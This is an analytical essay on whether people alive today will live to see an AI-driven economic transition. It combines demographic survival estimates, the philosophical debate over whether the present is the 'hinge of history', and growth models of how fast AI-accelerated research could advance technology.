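The rows for 2040, 2060, 2075 and 2100 are estimates that could be off by a percentage point or two, because the published age groups don't line up with those years. The 2075 row matters most. Today's two billion children under 15 will be between 49 and 63 that year, and if 8 per cent of them have died, about 1.84 billion will remain. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects 2.2 billion people aged 65 or over by the late 2070s, and adding them gives just over four billion, or about half of today's population. The share still alive falls by about 1.3 points a year around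 then, so a two-point error would move the year it reaches half by less than two years.

The 2100 figure is rougher. The Pew Research Center reports a projection of 2.4 billion people aged 65 and over in that year, and Global Issues' *The Profound Rise of the Elderly* (2025) projects 0.95 billion aged 80 and over, or 9.3 per cent of the population. People alive today who survive to 2100 will be 74 or older, so their number must fall between those two. Campbell's *Who Survives to 2098?* found a similar share for the United States, where about 15 per cent of people now alive would be alive in 75 years.

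The share of people alive in 2026 who survive to a later year depends only on death rates, which change slowly. The UN's population projection for 2100 has dropped by about 700 million in a decade, partly because birth rates fell faster than expected, but that doesn't affect the surviving share, which excludes anyone born after 2026. COVID-19 cut world life expectancy from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 at its lowest, according to the United Nations, and life expectancy has since recovered. Only something far deadlier would change the figures in the table much.

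The share in the table also depends heavily on the milestone. About 87 per cent of today's population will be alive in 2042, the AI Impacts survey's date for HLMI, but only about a fifth will be alive in 2098, the survey's date for full automation of labour.

### From a forecast to an expected share

Reading the surviving share off at a forecaster's median date gives too simple an answer. Half the probability lies after the median, when fewer people are left, and some of it may belong to "never". The expected share who see the transition begin takes all of this into account:

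expected share = sum over all years of p(t) × L(t)

Here p(t) is the probability that the transition begins in year t. If a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that it never begins, the values of p(t) add up to 80 per cent, and the remaining 20 per cent adds nothing to the estimate.

The early example is Scott Alexander's forecast, which puts a quarter of the probability before 2027 and a quarter after 2045. The late example is the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which gives an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and a median date of 2050 if it arrives by then. That implies a 40 per cent chance by 2050, 40 per cent between 2050 and 2100, and 20 per cent later or never.

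Neither forecast gives a probability for every year, so the table spreads each period's probability evenly across its years. It also assumes that the last 25% of Alexander's probability falls before 2100, and that the transition begins as soon as the milestone is reached.

| Forecast | Period | Chance | Average surviving share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | to 2027 | 25% | 99% | 25 points |
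| | 2027–2034 | 25% | 97% | 24 points |
| | 2034–2045 | 25% | 89% | 22 points |
| | 2045–2100 | 25% | 52% | 13 points |
| | **Expected share** | | | **84%** |
| Expert panel | to 2050 | 40% | 90% | 36 points |
| | 2050–2100 | 40% | 49% | 20 points |
| | later or never | 20% | counted as 0 | 0 points |
| | **Expected share** | | | **56%** |

Alexander's result falls to 71 per cent if the last quarter of his probability means that AGI never arrives. The panel's result could rise by three or four points at most if AGI is certain to arrive eventually, because so few people alive today will still be alive after 2100. It would rise by more if the experts think AGI is more likely to arrive just after 2050 than in the 2090s, which seems plausible.

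The assumption about when the transition begins makes a bigger difference. If the economy starts to change only ten years after AGI arrives, the panel's expected share drops from 56 to about 47 per cent. Someone who accepts the panel's dates and thinks companies will adopt AI slowly should therefore expect less than half of today's population to see the transition start.

### Will most people see it?

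The expected share differs from the probability that most people alive today will see the transition begin, which is the chance that it begins before about 2075. On the panel's forecast, that chance is 60 per cent, which adds the 40 per cent for the years to 2050 and half of the 40 per cent for the following fifty years. On Alexander's forecast, it is about 89 per cent.

These are close to the expected shares of 56 and 84 per cent, but the two measures can differ widely. A forecaster who is certain that the transition will begin in 2070 would have the same expected share as the panel, because about 56 per cent of today's people will be alive then. But this forecaster is sure that a majority will see it, while the panel leaves a 40 per cent chance that a majority won't. If the forecaster moves the date to 2080, the expected share falls only to about 44 per cent, but the chance that a majority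 will see it falls from 100 per cent to zero.

Someone asking how many people a policy should cover probably wants the expected share. The claim that "most people alive today will live through this" leaves out the uncertainty unless it comes with the probability that more than half of them will.

### Differences by age and country

A person's chance of living to see the transition depends mainly on their age. In a rough model of world-average mortality, a 70-year-old has a 2.6 per cent chance of dying within the year, and this risk doubles with every seven and a half years of age. On these assumptions, a 20-year-old can expect about 58 more years and a 70-year-old about 14. The 20-year-old has an even chance of being alive in 2086, and the 70-year-old in 2039.

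| | Alexander's forecast | Expert panel's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive today | 84% | 56% |
| A 20-year-old | 92% | 67% |
| A 70-year-old | 59% | 23% |

The choice of forecast matters much more for the 70-year-old. Using Alexander's dates instead of the panel's multiplies the older person's chance of seeing a transition by about 2.5, but raises the younger person's by less than 50%. For a 20-year-old who wants to know whether to expect a transition at all, the chance that it never comes matters more than whether it comes in 2034 or 2050. Individuals also differ from the average, and a healthy 70-year-old in a rich country may well have more than 14 years left.

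Even the youngest people alive today may not live to the end of the century. Many children born today will live well into the 22nd century even if life expectancy stops rising, according to Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023). But at the world life expectancy of 73.8 years given in Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026), the average baby born in 2026 would live only to about 2100.

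The share of people who would live to see it varies almost as much by country as by generation. The median age is 15.7 in Niger and 50.2 in Japan, according to Visic. By 2075, the older half of Japan's current population would be over 99, so nearly all of them will have died, along with many of the younger half. Half of the people now living in Niger would still be under 65. The difference will already be large by 2050. People now over 65 make up 30 per cent of Japan's population but less than 3 per cent of Niger's, and by then they will be at least 89.

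Death rates narrow this gap somewhat. Niger's people are younger, but at any given age they are more likely to die than people in Japan, and children face the largest extra risk. The gap may also narrow because the transition may begin at different times in different countries. If AI changes Japan's economy in 2045 and Niger's in 2065, many people in Niger will die before seeing a change that Japanese people of the same age have already seen. None of the forecasts used here gives dates by country, so they can't account for this difference.

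### Why subtracting the median age falls short

A quicker way to estimate how long people alive today have left is to subtract the median age from life expectancy at birth. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) does this with a world life expectancy of about 73 years and a median age of a little over 30, and rounds the answer to 40. The figures for 2026 give 73.8 − 31.1 = 42.7 years.

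People alive today have a mean of about 48 years left to live. This is the sum of the shares still alive in each future year, because each year adds to the mean only for the people who live through it. The subtraction gives a lower figure for three reasons.

- Life expectancy at birth includes people who die young. Someone who has reached 31 has already avoided those deaths, and can expect to live past 73.8.
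- The remaining life of a person of median age isn't the mean remaining life of the population. Subtraction would give an 80-year-old minus six years, when in fact people of 80 live several years more on average.
- Life expectancy at birth freezes today's death rates. The United Nations expects it to reach 77.4 years in 2054, so most people will live somewhat longer than current rates imply.

The shortfall would matter in planning a pension scheme, but it hardly matters for Bostrom, who compares his 40 years with a possible 1,400. Neither the 40-year nor the 48-year figure gives the date by which half of the people alive today will have died, though 48 years from 2026 happens to be close to it.

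### If AI changes death rates

All of these numbers use the UN's projected death rates, which assume slow and steady progress in health. AI could make actual death rates higher or lower than projected, and the effect on these numbers depends on whether that happens before or after the transition begins.

The share of people alive today who will see the transition depends partly on what happens before it. If AI helps researchers find better treatments for cancer or heart disease in the 2030s, more people will live to see a transition that starts in the 2050s. A pandemic designed with the help of AI would lower the share. Better medicine would help the old most, because they have the highest risk of dying before any given date. It can't do much to raise the share who see an early transition, because few people would die before it. Alexander's forecast gives a 75% chance of a transition before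 2045, and earlier deaths reduce the expected share who see one by then by only about four percentage points.

What happens after the transition begins could determine how many people live to see it end. Suppose it begins in 2045 and takes thirty years. At the UN's death rates, about 84 per cent of people alive today would be alive at the start and 50 per cent at the end, so about two in five of those who saw the beginning would miss the end. Bostrom considers a future in which superintelligence succeeds and medicine lowers everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent. Only about 2 per cent of those alive at the start would then die over the thirty years. In his simplest model, failure kills everyone immediately, so nobody would see the end.

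## Is it a mistake to think that our own time is special?

At least 100 billion people have lived so far, and trillions more may follow if humanity lasts. It would be quite a coincidence if people alive today were the ones to see AI remake the world. Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, says a suspicion of this kind kept him sceptical of his own thesis for many years. Philosophers have developed this suspicion into a careful argument, but they use it against the claim that the present is the most influential time there will ever be, which is bolder than the claim that we are living through a transition.

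### From Parfit's remark to a definition

The bolder claim got its name from Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who studied what people owe to future generations and who called the present "the hinge of history" in 2011. He had written in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he also said that the world had never changed so fast, and that if people acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. By 2015 he thought this might be the most critical part of the history of the universe, because the observable universe probably contains no other intelligent life. He offered almost no argument for these claims, except that an asteroid could wipe out a species that lives on only one planet.

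In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill tried to make the claim precise and concluded that it is probably false. He describes two views that could support it. The "time of perils" view, named after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that people became able to destroy themselves when they built nuclear weapons and will be in unusual danger until they grow wiser or settle other planets. The "value lock-in" view, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that superintelligent AI will soon allow whoever or whatever controls it to keep their values in force for the rest of history.

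MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources at that time rather than investing it. Expected good means the value of each possible result weighted by its probability. His version of the hinge claim is that people today are among the most influential ever, say the top million out of an astronomical number who will ever live.

He chose this definition because he wanted to know whether altruists should give now or save. At 5 per cent a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries. A donor who cares about the next billion years loses almost nothing by waiting that long, unless the present offers chances to do good that later generations won't have.

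The definition has some odd consequences. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do and could have talked him out of politics would count as highly influential, even if they never tried. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future would not count if they had no way of knowing it. A time when the danger of extinction is high but nobody can lower it would not be influential either, nor would an AI transition that changed everything but that nobody could steer.

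### The base-rate argument

MacAskill starts with a prior, the probability he gives the hinge claim before looking at the evidence. He sets it by treating each person as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. A random person in the United Kingdom, for instance, has a 1,000 in 66.4 million chance of being among the country's 1,000 strongest people. If humans settle a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people may come after us, and the chance of being among the million most influential people is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is one in 100 million.

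An earlier version of the argument, MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), counts centuries instead of people and uses a prior of about 1 in 100,000. Suppose there are 100,000 centuries, and one of them is the hinge, the most influential century. People in the hinge century are sure to see strong signs that they live in it, but people in one of every hundred other centuries see equally strong signs by mistake. The signs then appear in about 1,001 centuries, only one of which is the hinge. For even odds, the signs could appear in only one other century, so they would have to be about 100,000 times more likely in the hinge century than in an ordinary one.

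| How many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true | Probability of the claim after seeing it |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2 |

According to MacAskill, a well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides evidence of about strength 3, and statisticians call evidence of strength 100 "decisive". The case for a hinge consists of informal arguments about events that haven't happened yet, and he doesn't see how they could provide evidence thousands of times stronger than a trial does.

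He thinks a false-alarm rate of one century in a hundred is generous to the hinge claim, because people could have made the same mistake during the birth of Christianity, the Reformation, the start of the Industrial Revolution or either world war. He also quotes Li Si, a minister of the ancient Chinese state of Qin, who urged his ruler to conquer the other states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". Qin did unify China, but the dynasty fell about fifteen years later.

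A claim can have a tiny prior and still be easy to establish. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet a look at the cards is enough to confirm it. But if the cards are in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of history is like the perfectly ordered pack, because bad reasoning could easily lead people to it. People notice the events around them more than distant ones, and those who want governments to take extinction seriously have a motive to exaggerate the risk.

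His estimate in 2019 was between 0.1 and 1 per cent, although he called those numbers "very made-up". That is at least a hundred times his prior, so even he gave the evidence a lot of weight.

### How low should the prior be?

In *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020) thinks MacAskill should be surprised mainly by how early we live, rather than by the claim that our century is the most influential. If trillions of people are still to come, it is astonishing to be among the first 100 billion. Roughly a tenth of those 100 billion are alive today, so living in the most influential century would be only about ten times as surprising as living this early. Anyone who demands extraordinary evidence that this century is the most influential should therefore demand almost as much before believing that humanity is young.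 Shlegeris says this reasoning should make people doubt that they are early at all. The alternatives are that humanity has no long future, that people are living in a computer simulation of an early period, or that they are very confused.

This is a good answer to odds of one in a million trillion. Nearly everyone accepts the ordinary evidence that humanity is young, so the remaining question is whether early times tend to be influential. Shlegeris gives two reasons to think they do. A small population on one planet can die out in a single disaster, whereas a civilisation spread across the galaxy probably can't, and people may eventually invent technologies that permanently reduce the risk of extinction to near zero. But these reasons only suggest that the first few thousand years are more influential than the billions that follow, and they give no reason to think the 2020s are more influential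 than the 2520s.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's hypothesis is not the one Parfit had in mind. Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity does survive and goes on to fill the galaxy, so anyone who knew it was true could stop worrying about extinction. Mogensen suggests requiring only that the expected number of future people be astronomical, which allows for a serious risk of extinction.

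If N is the number of people alive now or in the future, in millions, then the prior probability of being among the million most influential of them is E(1/N), the average of 1/N over all the possible futures. This can be very different from 1/E(N), which is one divided by the average population. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that today's eight billion people are the last, and a 90 per cent chance that a trillion trillion more will follow. If today's people are the last, each has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being in the top million, so E(1/N) is about a tenth of that, or 1 in 80,000. In the same example, 1/E(N) is about one in a million trillion.

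Mogensen is right about the mathematics, and his correction raises the prior by thirteen orders of magnitude. The corrected prior is still almost as low as the 1 in 100,000 that MacAskill used in 2019. Nearly all of that probability comes from the case in which humanity dies out soon, so the correction gives little hope to anyone who wants to shape a long future.

The prior also depends on whether people count individuals or centuries. If there is a 10 per cent chance that this century is the last, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that it is the most influential one remaining, because it may be the only one. Counting centuries instead of individuals moves the prior from 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 10, so the prior can't settle much by itself.

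Ord proposed a different prior in the discussion under MacAskill's 2019 post. Some events, such as extinction or a permanent lock-in of values, can happen only once, because they rule out any later ones. If every century has the same unknown chance of such an event, the event is more likely to fall in an early century than in a late one. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if it has not happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a chance of 1 in 2,002 for the next century. Ord then measures time in lives lived rather than in years. He estimates that the people now alive are about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived, so he counts the next century as a twentieth of human history. This raises the chance to 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent on a variant of the rule that he prefers.

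MacAskill replied that the rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first person to live would have to be 50 per cent confident of being the strongest person in history, even if she knew that billions would follow. And if only three people ever lived, their chances of being the most influential would add up to three-quarters, when they should add up to one. Ord answered that he wouldn't use the rule for strength or beauty, only where an early event prevents later ones or where nobody knows how many people there will be.

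A harder problem for Ord is that his rule implies the event should already have happened. Measured in centuries, the rule gives humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without it. Ord conceded that this "reflects poorly on the prior", but he didn't think it ruled the prior out. MacAskill suggested that 2,000 centuries without the event are a reason to think the chance per century is very low.

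The 5 per cent figure therefore looks fragile, but Ord also has a point about MacAskill's prior. If this century turned out to be humanity's last, we would expect it to be among the most influential too. A prior that almost rules out an influential century therefore almost rules out extinction in the next hundred years, before any evidence about specific risks is considered. Shlegeris calculated that the original 2019 post implied an extinction risk of about 0.00000009 per cent per century, assuming a 0.01 per cent chance of surviving for a trillion years and the same risk in every century. MacAskill has since reworded the argument to avoid this result, as Shlegeris acknowledges, and in his reply to Ord he was sympathetic to making early people more likely to be influential. He and Ord still disagree about how much more likely, and neither can prove his answer.

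Donors may not need to compare the present with the distant future. They can probably save money and pass it on for only a few centuries, perhaps a thousand years, so they need to know only whether the present is more influential than the next ten centuries. MacAskill thinks his argument still applies, because billions of people will live in that time. But if each of those ten centuries starts with an equal chance of being the most influential, the prior is 1 in 10. Evidence that is nine times as likely if the present is the most influential as if it isn't would raise that to even odds.

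### Has influence been rising?

MacAskill's other argument doesn't depend on a prior. Over the centuries, people have become more influential because they have gained knowledge and opportunities. Both should keep growing, so future people will probably be more influential still.

MacAskill asks readers to imagine a well-educated European in 1600 with money to give away. This person believed that witches could summon storms and that there were werewolves in Belgium, and probably regarded slavery as natural. Most of the threats to humanity's survival were unknown, and nobody could have prevented them anyway. MacAskill would rather this donor had saved the money for people today. He thinks the same holds, less clearly, for a donor in 1970, who couldn't have known about nuclear winter because scientists developed the idea only in the 1980s.

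Mogensen doubts that this fits MacAskill's own definition, under which influence depends on the good a person *can* do, calculated with today's probabilities. By that standard the donor of 1600 might have been very influential, even though ignorance made the right choice unlikely. Mogensen suggests instead measuring the good that past people would have done if they had tried to do the most good, given what they believed, and this change seems to preserve the comparison.

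It is harder to separate spending from investing. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investing, yet he seems to count changing a society's values as spending. Mogensen considers the obvious rule, that investing means using resources for the distant future instead of an immediate benefit. But then everything a donor does for the far future is investing, which leaves no choice between the two.

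Mogensen argues that even with a clear line, a rising return to spending isn't enough reason to save. People need to know whether investing beats spending today, and the return to investing may have risen just as fast. This is logically correct but slightly too simple. If the donor of 1600 could have passed money safely to the present, today's better opportunities would have made saving the better choice. The two returns could have risen together only if funds were often lost, stolen or spent on causes the donor would have hated. That is plausible, given four centuries of European wars and confiscations.

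Carl Shulman, a researcher whom MacAskill credits as a major influence, raised a more practical objection in a comment on the 2019 post: people take the best opportunities first. Eradicating smallpox did far more good for its cost than the global health projects available now, and founding a field such as AI safety does more good per person than making it 1 per cent larger later. An extra pound may therefore do less good over time even as knowledge grows.

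Influence also can't rise forever if it comes from the danger of extinction. Shlegeris points out that humanity is unlikely to last long at today's level of risk, so in any long future the risk must eventually fall close to zero. He agrees with MacAskill that the most influential year is probably still to come, perhaps the year somebody builds the first superintelligence. But that year could easily fall in this century, so the inductive argument gives donors a reason to wait, but not necessarily until after 2100.

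### An extraordinary era or an extraordinary century?

Karnofsky argues that any view of the present is extraordinary. Even a critic who thinks humans will need another 100,000 years to settle the galaxy has to place people now alive near the very start of that process. On a timeline of the galaxy, this critic's view and Karnofsky's would differ by less than one pixel.

A sceptic could say the expansion will never happen because it is impossible, nobody will want it or humanity will destroy itself first. Karnofsky gives such possibilities a combined chance of more than 50 per cent, but he thinks it would take wild confidence to treat them as nearly certain.

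These arguments support the claim that our era is special, but they don't address whether this century is. A period of 100,000 years contains 1,000 centuries, and Karnofsky's critic has no reason to single out the twenty-first. Karnofsky himself concedes that the critic's view lacks "the same urgency for our generation", and it doesn't help a person who wants to know whether to expect a transition before retirement.

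Karnofsky's other argument, which is meant to be more specific, is that growth can't continue at today's rate. *This Can't Go On* assumes that the world economy grows by 2 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10^70, times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

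Karnofsky wrote *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* to answer some readers who objected that human creativity could keep making life better without using more matter. Even if the limit is ten times further away than he thinks, today's growth remains a brief episode in a future of billions of years. His *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* raises a more serious objection, paraphrasing a common reaction to the argument as "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?"

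That reaction is largely justified. The calculation shows that this will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. If the most influential century must be one of those, and each is equally likely, there is about a 1 in 80 chance that it is this one. MacAskill calls rapid growth the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential, because people who invent things quickly are more likely to reach the technology that decides the future. But he notes that this could equally happen in a later century of fast growth. Fast change also makes long-term plans less reliable, which may reduce what donors can achieve.

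The growth argument supports the claim that this century in particular is special only if growth is about to accelerate. An economy that doubled every year would reach Karnofsky's limit within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within about 20. At the monthly rate, the fastest growth in history would happen within a single lifetime. The evidence for whether growth will accelerate soon has to come from AI and from models of economic growth, since the number of atoms in the galaxy has no bearing on the timing.

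To assess how far such general considerations go, Karnofsky's essay on the burden of proof, *Forecasting transformative AI*, starts with about a 10 per cent chance that a stable galaxy-wide civilisation begins within the next 100 centuries, or about 1 in 1,000 for each century. He puts the chance that this is the most important century, in one sense or another, at 15 to 30 per cent, which he admits is roughly a hundred times higher. More exactly, the evidence about AI would have to be between 180 and 430 times likelier if he is right than if he is wrong. On MacAskill's scale, a factor of 100 is decisive, so the forecasts would have to provide very strong evidence, though far less than a factor of 100,000 would require.

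Karnofsky also distrusts any rule of reasoning that would lead people in the most important century to deny that they live in it. Some people presumably live in that century, and they would lose the most by getting it wrong. Still, a rule that fails in one century and works in all the others isn't a bad rule unless that one failure does extreme harm. MacAskill agrees that it might. In 2019 he said that even a 0.1 per cent chance of living at the hinge of history could justify large investments in preventing extinction.

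### Living through a transition is a smaller claim

The low prior in MacAskill's argument comes entirely from the word "most", because only a million people can be among the million most influential. It doesn't apply to the question of whether a large change will happen within somebody's lifetime, since any number of people can live through a transition. A mill worker in Manchester in 1830 was living through the Industrial Revolution, though she had almost no say in how it went, and her grandchildren lived through a later part of it.

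That question needs its own prior. Karnofsky cites a report by Open Philanthropy that forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI) using as little information about AI as possible. The forecast is based mainly on how long people have been trying to build it, how many researchers and how much computing power they have used, and their lack of success by 2021. The field began only in 1956, so its failure so far is much weaker evidence that the task is extremely hard than thousands of years of failure would be. Its resources have also grown very quickly, so a large share of all the effort ever made will fall in the next few decades. The report's best guesses are an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, 13 per cent by 2060 and 20 per cent by 2100. Evidence only four times likelier if AGI arrives by 2100 than if it doesn't would raise that 20 per cent to even odds. The prior depends on how the report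 measures effort, and AGI might not transform the economy straight away, but no reasonable correction for these weaknesses would bring it anywhere near 1 in 100,000.

The low prior for the hinge matters to anyone who thinks that an AI transition would *have* to be the hinge. If a person gives a transition this century a 50 per cent chance, and gives this century only a 1 per cent chance of being the most influential, then the chance that the transition is the hinge, if it happens, is at most 2 per cent. Someone who is sure that superintelligence will settle the whole future can't hold both numbers. MacAskill used this conflict against Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account of superintelligence. But a person can also resolve it by doubting that the outcome will be permanent, or that anybody alive now can affect it, while still expecting the transition.

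MacAskill's views have changed since his paper appeared as a book chapter in 2022. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said he had "really changed" his view on AI timelines. He took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, and took the possibility of an intelligence explosion soon afterwards even more seriously. He now thinks that humanity is entering one of its most critical periods, which is a weaker claim than the one he had rejected. He gave recent progress in AI as the reason for the change, and did not point to any error in the base-rate argument.

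He still treats the date of the transition and people's influence over it as separate questions. In January 2026, he and Mia Taylor published *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, an article listed by Forethought, the research organisation where he works. His change of mind depends heavily on how quickly AI could speed up research once it can do the research itself, which he and Fin Moorhouse examined in a 2025 paper.

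## Could the change be fast enough to fit within a lifetime?

If AI learns to do research as well as people do, the next century's technology might arrive in ten years, or much of it might still take generations. Economists and philosophers have argued for both outcomes, many of them using the same equation. They disagree mainly about what would still slow progress once thinking was no longer scarce.

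### When does progress speed itself up?

The equation comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, δ is a constant, and R is research effort, which so far has mostly meant the number of researchers. The exponent λ describes how progress changes when more people work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is lower, they make less than twice as much because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how earlier discoveries affect later ones. It is positive if existing tools such as microscopes and computers make research easier, and negative if people have already made the easy discoveries.

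AI could make R depend on A, because better technology would mean more artificial researchers, or cleverer ones. If R rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes dA/dt = c · A^(λ+φ), where c is another constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c · A^(λ+φ−1). Every advance therefore raises the growth rate if λ + φ is above 1 and lowers it if λ + φ is below 1.

Suppose λ is 0.75 and technology takes ten years to double for the first time. If φ is 0.5, λ + φ is 1.25 and each doubling takes 16 per cent less time than the one before. If φ is 0, λ + φ is 0.75 and each doubling takes 19 per cent longer. Ten doublings make technology about a thousand times better.

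| λ + φ | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10 years | 5 years | 2 years | 52 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | 100 years |
| 0.75 | 10 years | 20 years | 48 years | 246 years |

A baby born at the start would be 52 at the end of the top row, but would have died well over a century before the end of the bottom one. The top row leads to infinitely many doublings within 63 years, so a shortage of energy or a limit on how good software can get would have to end it before then. In the bottom row, technology would still be about 23 times better after 63 years than at the start.

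Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean AI progress that keeps speeding up even if nobody adds people or computing power. They argue against the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. It wouldn't if each improvement made the next one sufficiently harder to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, companies have had to keep increasing their research effort just to hold growth steady.

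### What can ten thousand years of growth show?

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, argued that a loop of this kind ran for most of history with people in place of machines. More people produced more ideas, and the resulting technology fed more people. If so, population should have grown faster the larger it was, and Kremer found roughly that pattern from prehistory until the mid-twentieth century. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the larger the region, the more advanced its technology, with Eurasia and Africa together ranking first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

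Better technology stopped producing ever more researchers when richer people began to have fewer children and population growth, which peaked in the 1960s, slowed. The best historical argument for explosive growth is that AI could restore this link, because a company with more money can buy more chips and run more artificial researchers.

Two later attempts to extrapolate from the same history lead to different expectations. David Roodman (2020), then at Open Philanthropy, fitted an accelerating curve with random shocks to estimates of world output over about 12,000 years. In his median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047, which he took as a sign that growth is unstable, not as a literal forecast. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, saw three separate periods of steady growth. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the economy doubled about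 every quarter of a million years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore sped up roughly 250-fold, then 60-fold. Another speedup of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

Both patterns fit the record fairly well, which makes it hard to predict a date from it. Roodman's smooth curve implies that growth should already be speeding up, but since about 1970 growth has been slower than the curve suggests. In Hanson's version, a long stretch without acceleration is normal and gives no warning of the next jump, but he has only two jumps to generalise from. The early data are also very weak. Researchers infer world output in 5000 BC from rough population estimates and the assumption that most people lived close to subsistence, which is already a large part of Kremer's theory.

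The long record of economic growth is good evidence that a rate of a few per cent a year isn't fixed. But the case for another acceleration depends on whether a computer can substitute for a researcher, which the record can't show.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) start instead from current rates of progress in AI. They argue that once AI matches the combined effort of all human researchers, the following decade will more likely than not bring a hundred years' worth of technological progress.

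They first work out how much research this would take. World research effort has been growing by about 4 per cent a year, while total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, has been growing by about 1.25 per cent. A century of growth at that rate makes technology about 3.5 times better. For that to happen in ten years, technology has to improve ten times as fast.

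They set λ at 0.75, so raising the speed tenfold immediately takes 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5, times as much research effort. Discoveries also get harder as technology advances, so effort has to grow by 40 per cent a year to keep up the pace. Over the decade, that multiplies effort by another 29, to about 620 times its initial level. Without the sudden jump at the start, effort has to double roughly every year, making it about a thousand times larger by the end.

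Next they estimate how much research AI could supply. In March 2025 they estimated that the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and that the computing power available for running models was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Multiplied together, these rates mean that the number of artificial researchers of a given ability that could be run was growing about 25-fold a year.

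In their conservative scenario, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that AI reaches parity with human researchers just as power shortages stop training runs from growing, and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Each year, algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running models doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would produce more than 300 years of ordinary progress.

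This is why they say their argument doesn't depend on a self-improvement loop. They take φ to be −1.4, so λ + φ is −0.65, far below the level at which technology would accelerate by itself. Research effort grows in their scenario because people keep building chips and improving algorithms, much as they do now. A loop would make the change faster. They think there is a roughly even chance that AI would start one in its own software, and in their aggressive scenario, which includes such a loop, research effort rises a hundred trillion-fold.

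Even the conservative scenario makes optimistic assumptions. It assumes that training runs stop growing but algorithms keep improving at nearly the present rate for ten years, becoming 10,000 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that many algorithmic improvements help only when training runs also get larger. If so, algorithmic progress would slow at about the time the scenario depends on it most. The scenario also requires somebody to pay for a thousandfold increase in the computing power used to run models, and local opposition is already hindering data-centre construction. At least 20 American projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

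### What if experiments can't keep up?

Besides thinking, researchers grow cells, build prototypes and wait for patients to recover. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by assuming that physical work and equipment make up 30 per cent of research and don't grow. The amount of thinking then has to increase by a further factor of 3.7 at the start and by 57 per cent a year afterwards, instead of 40 per cent. Over the decade, this is roughly a 7,400-fold increase, which they round up to 10,000.

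That still leaves a thousand-fold margin, since AI research effort rises ten million-fold in the conservative scenario. (Their closing comparison uses ten billion for this scenario, which doesn't match their table.) But the allowance assumes that enough thinking can always make up for a fixed stock of laboratories. The economist Phil Trammell suggested a harsher test. Suppose researchers first do whatever they can in parallel, until almost all that remains is experiments that have to be done one after another. Extra research effort then helps only in proportion to its logarithm.

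In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse work this out for a ten million-fold increase in research effort. By the end of the decade, technology would be improving by 19.6 per cent a year, about 13 times the footnote's baseline of 1.5 per cent, though they concede that the case "no longer seems clear" once later discoveries also get harder. The average over the decade is lower, about 10.6 per cent a year, because research effort takes ten years to grow that much. That amounts to some 70 years of ordinary progress in ten, before allowing for harder discoveries. This would still be faster than any decade in history, but well short of the 300 years in their main estimate.

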